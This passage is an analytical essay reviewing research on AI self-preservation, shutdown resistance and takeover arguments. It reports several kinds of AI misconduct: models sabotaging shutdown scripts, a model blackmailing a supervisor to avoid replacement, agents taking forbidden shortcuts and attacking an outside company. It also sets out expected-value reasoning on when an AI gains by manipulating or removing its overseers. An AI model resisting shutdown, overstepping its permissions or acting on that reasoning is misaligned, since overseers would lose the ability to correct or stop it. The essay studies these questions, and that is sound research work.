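The goal here was an assigned task, and shutdown conflicted with it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda changed both the wording and the conflict in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

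| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says to allow shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| Prompt says shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted a model as complying only if its next action was to run the command, so a model that first tried to save its work or submit its answers early counted as a failure. Some failures in the second version were more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing its permission to run. In tests of 500 runs, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions.

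Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that the prompt confused it. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape-room player who finds the key and then hears a voice say that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume that getting round the voice was the real challenge.

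These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in these three models. If they had one, the threat of being wiped should have brought it out. They leave room for a weak one, though, since no failures in 1,000 independent runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%:

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

A model with that failure rate would resist about 3,000 times if it met the situation a million times.

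Palisade found that clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade's researchers suggested survival behaviour and unclear instructions as possible causes, but said these "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than the team's own. Compliance that depends so much on wording is good evidence that the models were weighing one instruction against another, but it is also a concern for anyone who has to write the instructions.

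Thorstad adds that in Palisade's test, nothing terrible would have happened if the model had kept running. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic may still comply with one when carrying on would lead to a catastrophe. He also cautions against generalising from a single task, especially when most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came from one model.

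### The same logic with a different goal each time

Commenters under the DeepMind post debated what such results mean for instrumental convergence. One critic argued that unclear instructions are the wrong explanation. In the critic's view, models reason that shutdown would stop them from achieving a goal, as the convergence argument predicts, but for now they prioritize following explicit instructions. The critic added that prompts can correct one instance of this behaviour at a time, but nobody can list every harmful thing that would help an AI with its task.

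One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. Narrow convergence means that a model protects itself because shutdown would interrupt its current task. General convergence means that training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself in any situation. The researcher thought that instruction following and narrow convergence fully explained the results.

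The critic answered that the argument needed only narrow convergence. Suppose an AI has a different utility function each time someone starts it up. It could work out from scratch each time that more power would help, and so behave much the same in every session even though its goals had nothing in common.

This is right about the logic of leaving the goal out, but the experiment also shows how much the AI's behaviour depends on its goal. Gemini behaved very differently when its goal was "solve these problems unless we stop you" instead of just "solve these problems". If developers can reliably add such a clause, real systems may be unlikely to end up with goals that lead them to resist being stopped.

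The researcher made much the same point, saying that the worst outcomes would be fairly easy to avoid if people could state an AI's goals and limits in ordinary language and have it obey. He was more afraid of a model with a long-term, unbounded goal of its own. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to measure how much control a prompt gives. Each test question comes with a short instruction that either urges the model to finish without interruption and keep control of its resources, or tells it to be open and accept being overruled. The measure is the difference in how often the model gives power-seeking answers under the two instructions.

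### Blackmail when only replacement is at stake

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, comes closest of any study to removing the goal conflict and still finding harmful behaviour. In the experiment that made it famous, which Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

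The study tested 16 models and separated two pressures: a conflict between the goal in the model's instructions and the company's plans, and the threat of replacement. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened only with replacement, and explicit instructions against causing harm didn't eliminate the blackmail.

If a successor would do the same work equally well, an agent that cared only about the work would lose nothing by being replaced. Blackmail in that case suggests that the model valued its own survival or that something other than a goal was responsible. If the model expected its successor to do the work worse, the blackmail could still have been a means of protecting the work, which is the kind of persistence that defenders of the takeover argument predict.

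Role-play is a serious alternative explanation for this result. An inbox that contains a deadline, a threat and a compromising secret reads like the opening of a thriller, and a language model may simply continue the story. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Instrumental Choices* that role-play tests make it hard to tell a model's ordinary tendencies from its compliance with a fictional part. They also report that changing whether the models took the situation for a test changed how they behaved. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) advise caution about whether the study measures self-preservation, how much of self-preservation it covers, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

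Training may also have taught models to favour survival, or at least to say that they do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing KEEP doesn't show that a model has a motive to preserve itself, and this caution applies to the whole field.

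Two other designs could help separate these explanations. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logically inconsistent decisions by having a model consider whether to replace one piece of software with another, first as the old software and then as the new. If the model defends the old software only when playing that role, the merits of the two programs can't explain its answers. Potter and colleagues, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), study models that act to preserve a different model. When the other model's survival doesn't help with the task, role-play or something learned in training is a better explanation than an instrumental goal.

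### Shortcuts that stop being useful

Another way to test the instrumental explanation is to keep the goal the same but make power useless for achieving it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this with ten models and seven computing tasks that an office might give an AI assistant. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team or disabling the control that would end a costly training run. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

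The versions differed a good deal. These figures are each out of 210 runs, some of them worked out from the differences the study reports:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | about 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | about 1 |

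The last two rows are probably the best evidence in any of these studies for an instrumental explanation. The models had permission to take the shortcut in both cases, but they almost stopped taking it once it no longer helped. A model that was playing a power-hungry machine, or that had picked up a general habit of grabbing resources, should have taken it more often. The numbers are small, but the records of individual runs also support the instrumental explanation. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first.

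But the incentive alone did not determine whether a model took a shortcut. When the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in any version, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs. All ten models had the same tasks and the same reasons to cheat, so the differences must come mainly from how their developers built and trained them. In a follow-up with the official procedure blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

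How often the AI takes shortcuts also seems to depend on its assigned goal. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, a rate of about 10%, compared with 1.4% for the other four. Part of the difference may be because some shortcuts were easier to find or worked better, so this isn't a clean comparison of goals.

Another benchmark, "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider its scenarios narrow and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. They also cite work by Mia Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found little scheming in realistic settings but large effects from prompt snippets that encouraged a model to act independently.

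Rare behaviour in a benchmark can still have serious consequences elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. If so, a goal as limited as passing a test was enough to motivate an attack on an outside company.

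### Interruptions during ordinary work

The Palisade test used one task and older models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of many different programming tasks and asked seven newer models to continue. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, where models fix software faults; Terminal-Bench 2, where they work by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and AI assistants. They tried six wordings of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their real operator.

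The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks and complied every time on SWE-chat. So newer models still sometimes resist shutdown, but this is uncommon when they can verify the request, and the rate varies with the task.

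One of the six requests comes close to removing the goal by saying that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the model's changes. This wording produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-chat, 0.3% of responses to it were non-compliant, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. An AI that protected itself for the sake of its task should behave this way, but so should one that was simply obedient or used to finishing what it started. The wording may also matter for other reasons, since an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer produced only 0.4% non-compliance on SWE-chat without cancelling the task.

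Another model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reasons given in them. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of them and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues don't list a desire to survive as a separate reason, though their "other" category could include it. They warn that a model's stated reasons don't establish why it acted as it did. Some of the failures were very mild. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

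Without the signature check, non-compliance rose sharply for some models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate went from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from zero to 23%. A sensible assistant should hesitate over an order that might come from anyone, so this rise doesn't show a hidden will to live. In a further test, the researchers hid a shutdown request inside files the models were reading, which the models should have ignored. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Gemini's low rate of resistance may therefore come partly from a readiness to obey any text it reads, which doesn't guarantee safety because an attacker could have written that text.

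### Consistent aims and scattered mistakes

All these studies look for particular bad actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a broader question: when a model goes wrong, does it look like a system pursuing the wrong goal or like a system with no steady goal at all? They gave the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

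Bias is the part of a model's error that is consistent, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

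In every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its errors that were scattered rather than consistent. Model size had mixed effects. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. Sonnet 4 answered a safety question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to survive. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

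This is a problem for takeover stories, because the AI in them has to stay on course through a very long plan. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovered, it would complete a 1,000-step plan only about 37% of the time. But AI systems can recover. Averaging several attempts reduced the scattered errors in one of the experiments, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to do the same, though an AI usually can't undo what it has done in the real world.

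Error-incoherence is also a share, the fraction of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while consistent errors become rarer or stay the same. If one model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a later model has 1 of each, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though both kinds of error have fallen. Differences between runs don't show that a model lacked a purpose within any one of them. The critic's AI with a new utility function every session would look incoherent on this measure and might still seek power each time.

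The researchers chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training objective was well specified. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. They also argue that few possible systems of this general kind would optimise for a fixed goal, so nobody should expect a model to do so without considerable effort. This counting argument has the same weakness as the others, because developers do put considerable effort into training models to achieve goals.

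### What present models can't show about stronger ones

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, using models available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. They found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use. For the most dangerous behaviour, such a study may never exist, because no responsible researcher would give an AI a real chance to escape human control just to see whether it would.

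That limit matters especially for the takeover argument, in which an agent's choice depends on its chance of success. A model that shuts down today may be content to do so, or may have nothing to gain by refusing. Both kinds of model would show the same low rates of resistance in a test, and they would behave differently only when resistance was likely to work. Most of these tests are also short and set a limited task, so they provide little evidence about an AI with the open-ended, long-term goals that critics and defenders agree are the dangerous kind.

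A capable model might also notice that it is in a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a model clearly said so in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but they couldn't rule out that models sometimes noticed without saying so. Judges who read the tests in *ShutdownMod* found the ones built from real conversations harder to recognise as tests, which should make the results from those somewhat more trustworthy.

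High rates of bad behaviour in today's models are also hard to extrapolate to future ones. The DeepMind researcher expects better models to be easier to instruct, because they will understand more of what people mean. His critic expects longer and more demanding training to strengthen instrumental reasoning. Changing the behaviour of today's models with prompts can't show which forecast is right, because it leaves their training the same.

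Another commenter proposed training a goal into a model, instead of writing it in the prompt, and then putting that goal in conflict with shutdown. This experiment would be more informative, and the researcher expected it to produce stronger resistance. A fuller version would train otherwise identical models towards many different goals and give them all the same opportunity to gain power. That is the most direct way to find out whether the goal makes a difference, but none of the studies described here does it.

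## Whether humanity's fate depends on what the AI wants

Since none of these experiments gives an AI a real chance to take power, what would happen to people if one did is still a matter for argument. Takeover stories often run three outcomes together: an AI gains power, humans lose control, and humans die. All three happen in the story of Sable, but each could happen without the next. For an AI with goal $g$, the chance that it takes over and kills us is

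$$P(\text{power} \mid g) \times P(\text{loss of control} \mid \text{power}, g) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{loss of control}, g)$$

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 36%. If a different goal changed only the last value, to 0.01, the result would be less than 1%, although an AI with either goal would be equally likely to take over.

Instrumental convergence bears mainly on the first factor. Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out premise by premise, adds two separate claims, that humanity would be completely disempowered and that this would be a catastrophe. Tarsney mentions three ways to complete the argument. Losing power might be catastrophic in itself, the AI might achieve a final goal that is catastrophic for us, or its best means of getting power might be to kill or enslave us. Only the second is directly about the final goal, so a writer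 who doesn't specify the goal has to rely on the other two or show that nearly every goal would be catastrophic.

### When one agent's power reduces another's

Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they're so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Each of them can therefore get any pizza, so they all have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time. They can't all have it if two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, because one can be sure of getting anchovies only if the other can't keep them off.

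Whether an AI's power reduces ours therefore depends on what it wants, what we want and who is willing to defer. People wouldn't defer to an AI that wanted to dismantle the Earth, so it could be sure of succeeding only if they couldn't stop it. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, but he doesn't settle when disempowering others is a convergent goal.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a related point by separating the power to do things from power over other people. Convergence concerns the power to do things, and one person can gain that without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but so can the patients. It takes a further argument to show that AI systems would use their abilities to disempower people, and Bales distinguishes three forms this could take:

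- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves;
- disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence how civilisation develops.

People could suffer one of these harms without the others. A rich AI might employ people, which would give it power over them but could leave their daily lives much as they were. To protect itself, it might only need to keep people from getting a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. People could have homes, friends and meaningful work in a civilisation whose direction they no longer influenced.

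Bales assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and won't care about human flourishing, but he still thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible if the systems have broad goals. A trading system that wants as much money as possible, with no time limit, has reason to get all the work it can out of people and to treat even slight interference as a threat. One that wants to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation.

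An AI's ability matters as well. A weak AI can't control people, and a very strong one may have little to gain from their labour or to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone, and he isn't sure it exists. Even there, trade might serve an AI better than force, since people could fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. An AI more powerful than that could still do great harm by taking resources people need or making the world less habitable. But he concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

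### Human override as a cost to any lasting goal

The preprint *The Veto Variable*, by Clark (2026), argues that an AI has a reason to weaken human control, and does so without any distribution over goals. Suppose an AI has a goal that takes time, and people can stop the AI or change its goal at any moment. Let $X^*$ be how much it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, $v$ the chance that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss if so. The AI can then expect to achieve

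$$X^* - vL$$

If an AI would make 1,000 of something without interference, and there is a 10% chance that people will intervene and reduce that to 400, its expected output is 940. That figure would be higher if people were less likely to intervene, whatever the AI was making. This is true of each goal separately, so the dispute about how to weight goals doesn't affect it.

Clark admits that his conditions make the claim nearly true by definition. The goal must require the AI to keep operating, which excludes a job it could hand to someone else. Achieving the goal must not require that humans exist and do well. And the AI must regard its goal as settled, which for Clark means that it sees no value in humans correcting its understanding of the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it.

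This last condition is the most doubtful. Suppose the AI in the example expects its overseers to catch errors that would have lost it 80 on average. Oversight then loses it 60 but saves it 80, so the AI is better off with people in charge. The condition becomes more plausible as an AI surpasses the people checking its work. It's also more plausible if the overseers would hate the AI's goal, because they would have no reason to help it succeed. So whether the argument applies to an AI depends partly on what the AI wants, although the argument was meant to work for nearly any goal.

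Even an AI that meets the conditions may do nothing about its overseers. Clark compares four responses: accepting the risk, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who might intervene, and removing them. If people supply electricity and repairs worth 100 to the AI, removing them saves it 60 and loses it 100. Suppose instead that it tries to influence them, at a cost of 5. It has a 50% chance of recovering 40 of the 60, and a 10% chance of provoking an intervention that costs it 600. The net gain is

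$$0.5 \times 40 - 5 - 0.1 \times (600 - 60) = -39$$

so the AI should accept the risk. If the chance of provoking people were 1%, the result would be about +10, and it should try. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough for a prediction.

Clark also considers an AI with a good goal. If the goal requires people to be alive and well, killing them all would defeat it. Minimising suffering is not such a goal, because an empty world contains no suffering. But overseers sometimes intervene for reasons such as legal liability or competition, which may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. The AI might therefore do more good, by its own standard, if it manipulated the few people able to stop it into never using the off switch, even though the switch still worked.

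Concern for the overseers' welfare might not prevent an AI from manipulating them. If 1,000 people oversee an AI that values 8 billion lives equally, ruining all of their lives would reduce total welfare by about one part in eight million. Clark thinks the AI's idea of welfare would have to forbid such manipulation outright, or count unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone under it. He allows that an AI whose overseers are already very unlikely to intervene has little to gain from managing them. If he's right about the other cases, an AI that cares about human welfare could keep people alive but still leave them without control.

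### Indifference and a little sunlight

Those who argue that people would die as well usually say that nearly any AI would be indifferent to them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that keeping today's humans happy, alive and free wouldn't be the best way for a superintelligence to get any of the strange things they expect it to want. They say the likely outcome is "relatively insensitive to the details of the AI's steering target", but they are describing AIs that don't care about us at all.

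Soares gives the reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI could burn living things for energy to launch its probes slightly sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. The Sun contains far more energy, but the AI could use both, and it gains from burning living things as long as they yield more energy than it spends collecting them. Taking the Sun's energy would kill us anyway, because the Earth would freeze. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. Bostrom had also described people as possible threats and as usable matter.

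The threat of a rival gives an AI a reason to control people, but it could do that without killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that an AI might become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, estimated that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares may be right that killing people would be easier, but if both options take almost none of the AI's resources, a very small preference could determine which one it chooses.

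In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. To leave a hole that let sunlight reach the Earth, it would have to give up about 0.000000045% of that energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it.

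We also can't count on buying the sunlight. Comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, doesn't guarantee that we could, because it assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do some work after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay. An AI will sell us sunlight only if what we offer is worth more to it than what it could do with the sunlight.

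Yudkowsky's argument works against the people he is answering, who think the size of the solar system will protect us. He also says that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on this condition. If so, people's survival depends on whether the AI wants to keep them alive at all. Goals without such a wish may all lead to much the same result, but even a weak wish to keep people alive could lead to a very different one.

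### What it would cost to spare us

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this the main point of his reply to Soares. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could otherwise get, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight, about half a billionth, falls within Christiano's range, so they disagree much less about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity than about whether it would be willing to do so.

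Christiano thought it quite likely that an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in. He expected the preferences of trained systems to be messy too, and knew of no plausible account of why an AI would reliably care nothing for the civilisation that made it.

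How much an AI must care about people to spare them depends on the form of its other goals. The paperclip maximiser that counted killing everyone as a loss of about $10^{30}$ paperclips would still kill them if sparing them meant giving up a billionth of its output, because that billionth is $10^{46}$ paperclips. For the AI that values paperclips by the logarithm of their number, giving up a billionth would lower the total value from 55 by less than a billionth, so almost any concern for people would be enough.

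Soares replied that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also said that an AI might care about something only roughly like humans. People who decided to preserve nature might still change it a great deal, perhaps to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI might replace us with improved versions, which Soares would count as killing us. But he did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would be denied even a small future, perhaps in a zoo that aliens had paid for.

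Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on the question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and counts as dead anyone they change beyond recognition without consent. He thinks that keeping people alive would cost well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and that keeping them only as digital copies might cost about a trillionth. On his estimates:

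- There's about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect others who care, such as aliens, to reward them for it.
- There's about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient, be racing one another, or never get around to acting on such a small priority.
- Overall, human extinction is about 25% likely, and about half of all people die on average.

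Multiplying the first two figures gives a chance of about $0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 70\%$ that a slight motive exists and is enough. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. They thought that training good enough to make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover, and that partial success would more likely lead to something like simulated humans who praise the AI all day. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from about 70% to about 10%.

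Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. In an early comment on Soares's post, he put the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about a third, but he later added that he thought it notably less likely. His estimates show how much depends on whether the AI's many wants include a small one that people would recognise as concern for them, though they can't settle how many people would die.

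If they do, people might survive but never regain control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as the default, with humanity keeping a tiny part of what it could have had. Greenblatt and Soares would regard that as a terrible loss too, because both care a great deal about the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them that death is nearly certain needs good grounds for saying so.

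### Killing people in order to win

The claim that an AI would give up little by sparing people applies to an AI that has already won. Christiano thought a secure AI wanting our atoms was a less likely cause of human deaths than AIs fighting one another, a fairly weak AI using threats or mass killing to take over, or an AI having preferences that conflicted with our survival. A few days' delay, which would barely matter to an AI with no rivals, could lose an AI at war most of what it hoped to gain. Soares expected such conflicts to be short because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quite easily.

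Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of taking over without killing anyone, and a 95% chance if it releases a plague first. If it values complete success at 1 and failure at 0, it will avoid the plague only when it values people's lives at more than about 0.05. Once it was secure, a value of one billionth, 50 million times smaller, might be enough for it to leave people the Earth. An AI could therefore care enough about people to spare them after it had won, but still kill most of them to improve its chances of winning.
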